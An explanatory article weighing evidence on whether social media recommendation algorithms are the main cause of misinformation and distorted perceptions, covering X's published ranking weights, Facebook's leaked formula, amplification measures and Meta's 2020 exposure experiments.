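# Are recommendation algorithms the main cause of misinformation and distortion on social media?

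## What would it mean for algorithms to be the main cause?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) hold far more posts than anyone could read. Software picks which posts each user sees and in what order, mostly by predicting what that user will react to. Many politicians, journalists and researchers blame this software for spreading falsehoods online and for giving users a warped picture of what the public thinks. Others put more weight on what users seek out, how posts spread between friends and followers, who makes money from those posts, and what politicians and older news media say.

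After the murders in the English town of Southport on 29 July 2024, false claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker spread across social media, and riots followed. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2025), in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, described the misleading and hateful messages as "amplified by the recommendation algorithms of social media companies". By contrast, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review of behavioural research, write that audience demand, "not algorithms, is the most important factor" in why people come to see falsehoods and extremist material.

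The committee's and the reviewers' statements can both be true. The committee says that algorithms added to the spread of some messages during one crisis. The reviewers rank the causes of exposure in general, using evidence mostly from the United States and Western Europe. Calling algorithms the *main* cause is also a ranking, and proof that they contributed does not establish it. One of the committee's witnesses, Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, said that X had merely carried the message and asked, if pigeons had carried it, "would we blame the pigeons?" The comparison is unfair because recommendation algorithms, unlike pigeons, affect which messages people see first, but the committee itself called for more research into how far these algorithms spread harm.

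### Basic terms

A recommendation algorithm is the software that selects and orders the posts, videos or accounts shown to a user. A ranked feed is one ordered by this software, and it often includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Engagement means measurable reactions to a post, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. An engagement-based ranking system predicts how much a particular user would engage with each post and places the posts with the highest predictions at the top.

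Exposure is what appears on a user's screen. Counts of likes and shares are a poor guide to it because people see far more than they react to and, Budak and colleagues add, decide what to react to in public partly by who might be watching. Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets compared with a stated baseline, usually a chronological feed. The committee reports that false or unfounded claims about the Southport attacker drew 155 million impressions (appearances on a screen) on X in twelve days. That total measures exposure, and working out how much of it was amplification would also require knowing how many impressions the same claims would have drawn in chronological feeds.

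Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person posting it means to deceive. Researchers often cannot check every post, so many studies instead measure exposure to untrustworthy sources, meaning sites, pages, groups or accounts that have repeatedly published falsehoods. The test for this varies by study. Distortion is a feed's misrepresentation of events or of other people's views. It can arise even if every post is true, as when a feed shows a user only the angriest posts from the opposing party. Audience demand is users' own wish for a kind of content, which they show by searching, following and subscribing.

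### Four outcomes

Algorithms might change what people publish, what appears on screens, what users believe, or what users think other people believe. People arguing about "the effect of algorithms" often switch from one of these to another.

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages, which teaches people which posts spread and gradually changes the information available to everyone. If so, ranking affects even people who read only a chronological feed, because the posts in it come from people who have learned to write for ranked feeds.

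Algorithms can also change what people see without changing what they believe. Clementson contrasts two experiments. In the first, researchers changed some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users saw different posts as a result, but several of their political attitudes showed no measurable change. In the second, a later experiment on X, the ranked feed shifted some political opinions. The Facebook and Instagram result is evidence that ranking affects exposure, but also evidence against a large short-term effect on those attitudes.

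The psychologist Jay Van Bavel is concerned with what users think others believe. In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, Van Bavel (2026) compares social media to a funhouse mirror because a small set of extreme voices dominates discussion and is mistaken for the public. Platform executives, by contrast, have described social media as a mirror held up to society. A user could hold accurate beliefs about vaccines and elections but still think that half the country holds a view that one person in twenty holds, and fact-checking would not help this user.

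### Compared with what?

To claim that ranking caused something is to compare what happened with what would have happened under an alternative to that ranking. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on which alternative is used.

The usual alternative to an algorithmic feed is a chronological one, and Australia has just written a version of it into law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told parliament in June 2026 that algorithms drove people to "more and more extreme positions" (MacroBusiness, *Albanese blames algorithms for Australia's ills*, 2026). In September, the government announced an alternative feed with content only from accounts the user follows (Xinhua, *Australian PM announces opt-out laws for social media algorithms*, 2026). On 25 November, parliament passed an act that will let users opt out of algorithmic feeds (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation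 requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026).

Switching to a feed of only followed accounts removes posts from strangers and may also change the order of the rest, though a platform can rank those by predicted engagement too. The switch doesn't change which accounts the user follows, so someone who followed extremist accounts because the algorithm suggested them will still see their posts. A comparison with a chronological feed therefore attributes some of the algorithm's past influence to the user. Budak and colleagues concede the more general problem that recommendations respond to what users want and users respond to recommendations, which makes the two hard to separate.

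A second possible baseline is a feed ranked for a different goal. Measured against that, the question becomes whether the platform's choice of goal is at fault, and the answer can be yes even where a chronological feed would be no better. Search engines give some idea of what is possible. Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies platform design, cites a 2019 test by the Stanford Internet Observatory in which only one of thirteen conspiracy-related queries on Google put an untrustworthy source in the top ten results. Google's software ranks too, with less weight on what will get a reaction. (A search answers a question that the user has typed, so the comparison with a feed is loose.)

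The third baseline is a world without the platform. Much public argument assumes this baseline, and it is the hardest to study. Budak and colleagues think questions about social media's total effect on society are probably unanswerable, and Williams notes in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* that nobody can test removing the platforms entirely. Researchers can pay some people to leave Facebook for a month, but those people still live among neighbours, journalists and politicians who use it.

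### A measure that mixed several causes

In October 2022 the Integrity Institute published an estimate of how much platforms amplify misinformation. Allen, in *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard*, defines a misinformation amplification factor for each false post:

factor = engagement on the false post ÷ average engagement on the same account's earlier posts

The earlier posts are those from the preceding two weeks, or the last fifteen if the account had posted little. If an account's posts usually draw 200 reactions and its false post draws 2,000, the factor is 10. The institute took the false posts from fact-checkers and averaged the logarithms of the factors, so that a few very large factors would not dominate the result.

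| Platform | Average factor | 90% confidence interval | What counted as engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 35 | 25–51 | Likes, replies, retweets |
| TikTok | 29 | 9.5–91 | Views |
| YouTube | 6.1 | 3.3–12 | Views |
| Facebook | 4.2 | 3.5–5.0 | Reactions, comments, shares |
| Instagram | 2.9 | 2.4–3.5 | Likes, comments |

Allen attributes Twitter's 35 to the retweet button rather than the algorithm. The button passed a post on with a tap and a confirmation, and retweets would carry a post far beyond its author's followers even in a chronological feed. For TikTok, where most views came from recommendations, Allen points to ranking. The two similar numbers therefore have largely different explanations, and in both cases some of the extra engagement would come from people simply liking the post.

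How the posts are selected matters even more. Fact-checkers are more likely to notice a post that has already spread, as Allen acknowledges, and almost any post chosen for having spread will beat its author's average. An account's most popular true post would also have a high factor. There is an opposite bias for accounts that habitually post falsehoods, because those posts raise the account's average and so lower the factor. Allen interprets the factor only as an estimate of how much extra distribution a "well crafted lie" can expect. That is useful to know about a platform, but it doesn't measure how much ranking amplifies posts compared with a chronological feed.

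The comparison within Facebook is more informative because it at least holds the company constant, though video differs from text in other ways. Video on Facebook had a factor of 14, against 4.2 for the platform overall, and Allen attributes the gap to Facebook's heavier use of recommendations for video. Science Feedback's later *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) compares the influence of repeat misinformers with that of credible sources. This avoids judging a post by its own author's average, but it too measures the combined effect of ranking, sharing tools and audience demand.

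### When causes multiply each other

Even with perfect data, it would be hard to identify a main cause, because causes interact. Suppose researchers could switch engagement-based ranking and strong audience demand on and off, and counted false posts per 1,000 views. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Weak demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 2 | 8 |
| Ranking | 3 | 20 |

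With both ranking and strong demand, the platform shows 20 false posts. Removing only ranking reduces the count to 8, a cut of 60%. Removing only strong demand reduces it to 3, a cut of 85%. A critic of algorithms could truthfully attribute 60% of the false posts to ranking, and a defender could truthfully attribute 85% to demand. The shares add up to 145% because most of the false posts need both causes, so both sides count them.

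Together the two causes account for 18 posts, the difference between 20 and 2. One way to make their shares add up to that total is to average each cause's effect over both orders of removal.

- If ranking goes first, its removal saves 12 posts (20 to 8), and removing demand then saves 6 (8 to 2).
- If demand goes first, its removal saves 17 (20 to 3), and removing ranking then saves 1 (3 to 2).

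Ranking's average is (12 + 1) ÷ 2 = 6.5 posts and demand's is (6 + 17) ÷ 2 = 11.5, which sum to 18. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't follow from the data. With two causes, it always agrees with simple removal about which one is larger, so demand is the main cause in this example by either method. The methods can also rank the causes differently when there are three or more.

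Ranking still matters here, even though it is the smaller cause. A 60% cut is large, and a company can change its ranking software, whereas nobody knows how to stop people from wanting false stories.

The columns of the table can also represent two kinds of user. Ranking adds 1 false post per 1,000 views for people with weak demand and 12 for people with strong demand. If 95% of users have weak demand and everyone sees the same number of posts, ranking adds an average of about 1.6 false posts per 1,000 views. A study that reported only this average would make ranking look nearly harmless and miss its much larger effect on the other 5%.

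### What each kind of study can establish

A field experiment randomly assigns real users of a working platform to different conditions, such as a ranked or a chronological feed. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute a reliable difference between the groups to the feed. This is the best available evidence on exposure and belief for the people, platform and months studied. The results may not apply to other years, because, as Budak and colleagues point out, problems may have been worse before Facebook began responding to outside criticism in 2016 and YouTube in 2019.

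Audits measure what a platform shows people, but they cannot establish on their own what anyone came to believe. They use either automated accounts or real users' feeds. Researchers can isolate the software's effect by making an automated account follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the top recommendation, but no real person behaves quite like that. Real users' feeds record what people actually saw, but they reflect years of the users' own choices as well as the software's effect.

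Correlational studies observe people without assigning them to different conditions. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic, and paired their survey answers with records of their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Because the analysis separates changes within a person from differences between people, fixed traits such as education are less likely to bias the result than in a one-off survey. Something else that changed at the same time could still hide or mimic an effect. The study also examines platform use in general, so it provides only indirect evidence about ranking.

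In a simulation, researchers put artificial users on an artificial platform. They can follow the whole system for as long as they like and show that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome, given certain assumptions about behaviour. They need other evidence to show whether the mechanism operates on a real platform.

Experiments on individual users miss the effects of ranking that reach everyone on a platform, and a larger sample would not fix this. Imagine that a platform moves 1% of its users to a chronological feed. Everyone who posts still writes for the other 99%, and the friends of the people in the experiment still repost what ranking has shown them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ranked group sees 12 false posts per 1,000 views and the chronological group sees 10, but that users would see only 5 if the platform had never ranked posts, because fewer people would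 have learned to write false ones. The experiment would measure an effect of 2 when the full effect is 7, because the other 5 appear in both groups' feeds and cancel out in the comparison.

The hidden part could also reduce misinformation, if a platform demoted falsehoods and so discouraged people from producing them. Clementson's commentary gives a reason to expect a harmful effect on supply but doesn't measure its size. Measuring it would require comparing whole communities or countries with different ranking, or periods before and after a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

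## How does a feed algorithm choose posts, and why might it favour falsehood?

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation algorithm, so much of outsiders' detailed knowledge of ranking comes from that code. It covers "For You", the ranked feed that users see by default. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that Twitter used the same standard kind of system as most major platforms.

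### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. X (2026), in the notes that accompany its code, describes two main sources, which are a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows and a search across the whole platform. For the search, a model turns the user's past activity and every post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Somebody who often replies to posts about vaccine injuries will probably get more of them this way, from accounts they don't follow. Together the sources supply a few thousand posts, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code.

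A first set of filters, none of which checks accuracy, removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts they have blocked, and posts containing words they have muted.

A neural network then looks at what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared, and estimates how likely this user is to react to each remaining post in each of many ways. The reactions include liking, replying, reposting and following the author, but also blocking the author and reporting the post. The software combines the estimates into one number:

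score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the reactions

The network learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour, and the company chooses the weights. Unwelcome reactions such as reports have negative weights.

In the version JOPR describes, the software then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account can't fill the feed. Posts from strangers keep 75%. The software then sorts the posts and takes the top 50. A second set of filters checks these for spam, violence and other rule-breaking, and the user gets 35. What the user does with those 35 is added to the record the network uses to make its next predictions.

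### A worked example

Twitter released its code on 31 March 2023 and published the weights in a separate file. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023) reported from this file that one reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author responded to was worth 75. Twitter soon changed the weights, and the new ones date from 5 April, according to ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023). Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply.

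Suppose the software is comparing an accurate post with a provocative false one for a single user. The probabilities here are invented, and the example leaves out all other reactions.

| | Like (weight 0.5) | Repost (weight 1) | Reply (weight 13.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate post | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| Provocative false post | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The accurate post scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.062, and the false post scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.29. The false post scores almost five times as much even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. Nearly all of its score comes from the expected reply, which counts the same whether it agrees with the post or calls it a lie.

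The result depends on the assumption that the false post provokes ten times as many replies. A dull false post would rank below an interesting true one under the same weights.

### What X has published since

X published newer code in January 2026, but researchers told Engadget that it was of little use for understanding how the platform works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). A May update added a small trained model that outsiders could run. X did not publish the new system's weights until 13 August. Antipov gives the fullest list of them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026).

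| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights in X's code multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular user will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to make any difference. Many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and the next day X's developers added a note to the code to correct them.

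With the August weights, the accurate post in the example scores 0.045 and the false one 0.12, so the false post scores just under three times as high, down from almost five times. If the user also had a 0.2% chance of tapping "not interested" on the false post and none on the accurate one, the false post would lose 0.086 and drop to second place. Negative weights this large can therefore outweigh many expected replies. But the network makes these predictions for each user separately, and somebody inclined to believe a false post is probably less likely to tap "not interested", so the penalty has the most effect for users who would have objected to the post anyway.

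JOPR found that when two people follow each other, the weight on replying to the other's original posts is 20 instead of 5. If the posts in the example came from people the user follows and who follow the user back, the false one would score more than five times as high as the other.

X keeps adjusting the weights. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the code as it stood in early December 2026, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. X has also created labels for posts that fish for replies, and says in the label's description that predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". Without its reply points, the false post would score 0.02 under the August weights, less than half the accurate post's score. Mick couldn't confirm that the label already affects feeds, because one switch is missing from the public code. Another new rule, which X has left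 switched off, targets a pattern that the company calls "negativity". It would take 70% off the score of a stranger's post if people clicked its links unusually often, or if its reposts exceeded 7% of its likes.

One change since 2023 goes in the opposite direction. Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula apparently ignored how long people look at a post, because people stare at things they would never choose to endorse. The August 2026 code counts viewing time but gives it little weight. By JOPR's calculation, 125 seconds of viewing add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

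Outsiders still lack the data. The August release includes training code, but the experiments that people outside X can run with it use synthetic data and scaled-down settings. Narayanan explained in 2023 that a platform can't publish its trained models because they learn from what users did, and releasing them would violate users' privacy. The trained models also matter more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Anyone can now look up how much weight X gives a reply, but to know whether falsehoods benefit, one would also need to know which posts the model predicts people will reply to.

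### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has not published its weights, but leaked documents show some of them. In January 2018 the company announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) summarises the change as giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers, small pages and groups of people who aren't friends.

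Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, passed internal documents to journalists in 2021. Citing those documents, The Wall Street Journal reported that an early version of Facebook's formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment, and 30 for a substantial comment. Like Twitter's formula, it weighted a written response far above a like. Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, noticed the resemblance as soon as Twitter's weights came out.

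The Washington Post, which also obtained the documents, reported that Facebook's own data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that attracted the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of that emoji in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation and were no less active on the site.

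The 2019 finding is a correlation between one kind of reaction and one kind of content. What happened after the cut is better evidence, because the company changed a weight and exposure to misinformation fell, although outsiders have not been able to check the analysis. It also suggests that the extra falsehood was not the price of keeping people on Facebook. (Publishers and political parties had meanwhile adapted their posts to the 2018 formula, which is a separate effect.)

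### The argument from reactions to falsehood

The usual case against engagement-based ranking goes as follows:

1. The score does not measure truth.
2. People react more to posts that surprise them or make them angry.
3. False posts are surprising or infuriating more often than accurate ones.
4. Ranking by predicted reactions therefore moves false posts up the feed.

X's code supports the claim about truth as far as the score goes, because no term in the formula stands for accuracy. But a platform can account for accuracy in other parts of the system. X labels posts for spam, malicious links, hateful content and breaches of its rules on elections and civic life, among other things. Some labels leave a post visible to the author's followers but keep it out of other users' feeds. One of the civic labels can confine a post to the author's own page. Platforms can also lower the score of everything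 an untrustworthy source posts. Narayanan wrote in 2023 that platforms were increasingly demoting borderline posts without telling anyone.

With measures like these in place, the argument no longer holds for falsehoods that a platform has already identified. But the measures do much less to stop a rumour that is an hour old. For example, a false name for an attacker can reach most of its audience before anyone has established the real one.

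The claim about anger and surprise has support from psychology. William Brady and colleagues, in a 2023 review summarised in Neuroscience News' *Social Media Algorithms Distort Social Instincts and Fuel Misinformation*, argue that people are predisposed to learn from prestigious figures and members of their own group, and to pay attention to moral and emotional information. These habits served small communities well because the information was usually reliable. Software that selects for engagement favours posts with the same qualities, whether or not they are accurate. The review builds its theory from earlier studies and does not test it on a feed. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports a more direct finding about X.

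But if ranking favours emotional posts regardless of accuracy, it also favours emotional posts that are accurate. A true report of a massacre is as upsetting as an invented one. Ranking on emotion raises the *share* of falsehood in a feed only if false posts are more provocative on average than the true posts they compete with.

There is good reason to expect false posts to get more engagement, because someone inventing a story can pick the most shocking version, whereas a reporter is limited to what happened. Facebook's finding about the angry emoji supports this. But a lot of misinformation is boring, and true news is often interesting. Users may also prefer reliable news, and they can show this through actions the software counts. They might copy a link to a newspaper's investigation to send to a colleague, which X weights forty times as heavily as a like, or tap "not interested" on an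 obvious hoax. For users who behave like this, engagement-based ranking would push false posts down.

Whether a feed algorithm favours falsehood therefore depends on how people react to false posts and how much weight the algorithm gives each kind of reaction, so the answer can differ between platforms and between users of one platform. It also depends on which posts the algorithm has to choose from. If someone follows three news agencies and a gardening club, and has never reacted to anything dubious, the algorithm may have few false posts to promote.

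### Feedback loops

A single score affects a single screen. Its effects can grow because the software learns from reactions to posts that it chose to display.

One feedback loop comes from the user's own replies. For example, a person replies to a post claiming that an election was stolen. The reply enters their history, the platform-wide search finds more such posts, and the network predicts a higher chance that they will reply to them. If they do, even to argue, the prediction rises further. The user can interrupt the loop by tapping "not interested", but only if they know that the button matters. Narayanan considered the large weight given to that button one of the better features of the 2023 formula.

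Users' early reactions create another feedback loop. Messing explains that the first few minutes after someone posts on Twitter strongly influence who sees the post later. As reactions come in, they start to outweigh all the other information the model has about the post. A small early lead, whether from merit, luck or a group of determined supporters, can therefore grow into a large one.

Because of these loops, nobody can work out amplification from the weights alone. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warns that the final increase in reach could be less than double or more than fourfold, because a higher score leads to more exposure, which leads to more reactions and then to new scores.

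D'Ignazi and colleagues built a small feedback loop. Each list they compiled had ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions: extreme left, moderate left, centre, moderate right and extreme right. Participants clicked on one article and then said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither on social media. The events concerned gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

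In the first experiment, in May and June 2025, 432 Americans saw the articles in random order. Three habits stood out.

- People preferred articles near the top. Each step up the list multiplied the chance of a click by about 1.09, so the first article was a little over twice as likely to get the click as the tenth, other things being equal.
- They preferred their own side. Participants at the extremes chose articles matching their position about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and participants in the centre about twice as often.
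- Participants with extreme views reacted more. About 50% of those on the extreme left and 47% of those on the extreme right would like or share what they had clicked on, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

The second experiment had 1,534 participants, and each person's choices reordered the list of articles for the next. Each click gave an article 1 point of popularity, or 1 + η points if the user then liked or shared it. A second setting, λ, controlled personalization. A click counted fully in the list for the user's own camp (left, centre or right), but its points were multiplied by 1 − λ in the lists for the other two. The neutral ranking set both η and λ to 0, so everyone shared one list ordered by clicks alone. The engagement-driven ranking set η to 100 and λ to 1, so a click followed by a like or share gave an article 101 points, and only a camp's own members shaped its list.

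The researchers ran three separate lists for each topic and ranking, with about 253 participants contributing to each. These were the articles' average positions, where 1 is the top of the list:

| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Engagement-driven, left | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
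| Engagement-driven, centre | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Engagement-driven, right | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The neutral list put centrist news near the top, so ranking by popularity did not favour the extremes on its own, even though the participants themselves leaned towards the ends of the spectrum. When likes and shares counted heavily and each camp had its own list, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2 for right-leaning participants. Left- and right-leaning participants clicked on about 20% more extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist participants' choices did not change significantly.

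The average article clicked was further from the centre under the engagement-driven ranking on all four topics, but the difference was not significant for climate change. The gap between what left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on widened for every topic except gender policies. These tests are less reliable than they would usually be with this many participants, because each click changed the list for the next person. Grouping the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 gave the same pattern of significant results. Treating each list as a single observation would be a stricter test, but three lists per topic and ranking are too few for that.

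The experiment changed both settings at once, so it can't separate their effects. To do that, the researchers simulated users with the habits measured in the first experiment. In the simulations, both settings pushed clicks towards the extremes and moved the camps further apart, and personalization generally had the larger effect. The simulations had matched the human results fairly well (a correlation of 0.88 across topics and rankings), which is some reason to trust them on combinations that weren't tested on people.

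How far this applies to a real platform is uncertain. The participants were paid, they picked from a short list with political labels on it, and a reward of 100 clicks for one like is severe. But the researchers note that real users can react many times and in many ways, which might make the loop stronger. The label "extreme" is also slightly too strong, since it covers outlets that the rating site Ground News calls "Left" or "Right" as well as "Far Left" or "Far Right".

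The experiment measured the articles' politics, not their accuracy, so it bears only indirectly on misinformation. It shows that a small group who react more than others can shift a ranking towards their own tastes and change what milder users on their side click on. Whether the same loop spreads falsehoods or accurate reporting would depend on which the most reactive users prefer.

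## How much false content do people see?

Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, according to a survey that Budak and colleagues cite. Researchers who measure exposure get much lower figures. In 2020, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median American Facebook user saw. That is a share of everything in the feed, including friends' photos, rather than of news alone. But if news made up a twentieth of that feed, untrustworthy sources would have supplied at most 22% of the news, still far below what people estimate.

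### Large counts and small shares

Budak and colleagues argue that many alarming statistics are true but leave out how much content people see in total. Before the 2016 US election, posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook but made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds. The *Research Compendium*, a University of Pennsylvania list of research summaries, reports that deceptive networks reached at least 40 million American users of Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election but supplied only 0.3% of what those people saw.

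A small share of false content doesn't prove that the harm was small. The right denominator depends on the harm in question, and a share of all content over several months is a poor way to judge the role of false claims in a riot. The false claims about the Southport attacker were surely a tiny part of everything on X that summer, but they were probably a large part of what people saw about the attack in the first two days.

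Exposure is also uneven. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, so the typical user saw even fewer of them than the average.

The reviewers also object that journalists and researchers often treat engagement as exposure. In one American study they cite, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Looking only at the widely shared links would therefore overstate fake news sites' share of clicks almost threefold.

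### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Most of the studies in the 2024 review had no direct record of what appeared on people's screens. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) drew on such a record. The researchers, two of whom, Brendan Nyhan and Emily Thorson, also wrote the review, worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and used data on every active adult account in the United States. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade-press report on the paper, they counted a Facebook page, group or website, or an Instagram account, as untrustworthy if it had at least two strikes from Meta for posts that outside fact-checkers had rated as misinformation.

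| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| US adult accounts | 231 million | 200 million |
| Untrustworthy sources' share of what the median user saw | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Accounts that received about 80% of this content | 53 million (23%) | 22 million (11%) |
| Untrustworthy sources' share of what the most exposed 2.5% saw | 14% or more | 10% or more |

Exposure on Facebook was concentrated in a large minority of accounts. The top 23%, or 53 million accounts, each received on average about 13 times as much of this content as an account outside that group. Exposure to dubious links on Twitter in 2016 was far more concentrated.

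The most exposed 2.5% amount to almost 6 million Facebook accounts. At least one in seven (about 14%) of the posts they saw came from a source that fact-checkers had caught spreading misinformation more than once. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, writes in an article for the university that such sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content these users saw from pages and groups. The 60% figure is more relevant to their politics, and the 14% figure to how they spend their time on Facebook.

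AdNews reports that most of the exposure came from sources users had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshared posts. This is evidence against the idea that Facebook's algorithm was mainly showing strangers' falsehoods to people who had shown no interest in them. The algorithm may still have contributed, because it decided how high to place posts from followed pages and may have suggested some of those pages. The result could be quite different on a platform like TikTok, where most views come from recommendations.

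### Three months with fewer untrustworthy posts

The researchers also ran a field experiment with nearly 16,000 consenting users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feed. Their exposure to these sources in the feed fell by about 70%. On Facebook, average daily views of such content went down from 5.6 to 2.6, and on Instagram they went down from 22.9 to 10.6, a fall of about 54% in both cases. This fall was probably smaller because people still came across the same sources in other parts of the apps.

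The team had specified ten outcomes in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarization and trust in the media. They found no statistically significant effect on any of them, even among participants who had seen a lot of this content before the experiment.

This result limits how much Facebook's algorithm can have affected beliefs through exposure to these sources. If removing most of that exposure made no measurable difference over three months, removing only the algorithm's share, whatever its size, would presumably have made none either for these participants.

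Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues conclude that such changes are "unlikely to have immediate effects on attitudes and beliefs". Others have stated the conclusion without the word "immediate". The Washington Post's editorial board wrote that removing the material changed beliefs by "approximately zero", and used the finding to argue against taking down false content at all, in a piece reprinted in The Vindicator as *U.S. democracy doesn't require the truth police* (2026). Magdalena Wojcieszak, a co-author of the paper, also goes further than it does, saying in a University of Warsaw article that the project's research as a whole shows that changes to platforms' algorithms "do not influence users' political opinions and attitudes". Wojcieszak's explanation is that people who encounter this content already have firm views, which may be why they look for it.

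Rizoiu points out that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and about 12 of 1,050 on Instagram. Even persuasive posts might have no detectable effect in such small numbers.

The objection is weaker for heavy viewers. Someone who gets 14% of 250 daily posts from untrustworthy sources sees 35 of them, and a 70% cut would remove about 25 a day. If that person's beliefs depended on regularly seeing falsehoods, three months of seeing far fewer should have had some effect. But the study can't have included many such people. If the volunteers resembled American users in general, about 400 of the 16,000 would have been in the most exposed 2.5%, or roughly 100 per group on each platform. A more precise estimate would have required including people who saw much less of this content. The evidence is therefore weakest for the users Budak and colleagues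 most want platforms to worry about.

The volunteers may also have differed from other users. People who believe Facebook is part of a plot are probably less likely to join a study run with Facebook, though nobody knows how much this affected the results.

From around early November 2020, Meta was also using 63 emergency measures to reduce the falsehoods shown to all users, so the control group saw fewer than normal. Rizoiu cites an estimate that the measures cut untrustworthy sources' share of ordinary feeds by about 24%. At that rate, an experiment that would otherwise have removed four posts a day from untrustworthy sources would have removed three. The smaller reduction made any effect harder to detect, but is unlikely to have hidden a large one.

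A more serious problem is that the experiment lasted only three months, while people form political loyalties over years. Like any experiment on individual users, it also could not measure what would happen if these sources lost most of their audience at once.

Meta's involvement is a further concern. Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and the company paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks* (2026), they also insisted from the start on publishing whatever they found, which is decent protection against a buried result. But the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission", and outsiders can't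 repeat the measurements, which all came from Meta's own systems.

### Misleading posts that fact-checkers never flag

All the 2020 figures depend on what fact-checkers caught. Rizoiu notes that Meta's partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Software then matched the fact-checkers' verdicts to other copies of the same claims, and Meta labelled about 180 million pieces of content that year. Any source this process missed counted as trustworthy.

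Judging whole sources can also overstate the amount of false content, because much of what an untrustworthy source publishes is true. The real share of false posts could therefore be lower or higher than 1.1%. The 1.1% figure also omits accurate reports that people use to mislead. *Scientists demonstrate how reliable news sources are weaponized to spread falsehoods* (Petrova, 2026) describes research showing that users who often share fake news also share selected articles from reputable outlets to support false claims.

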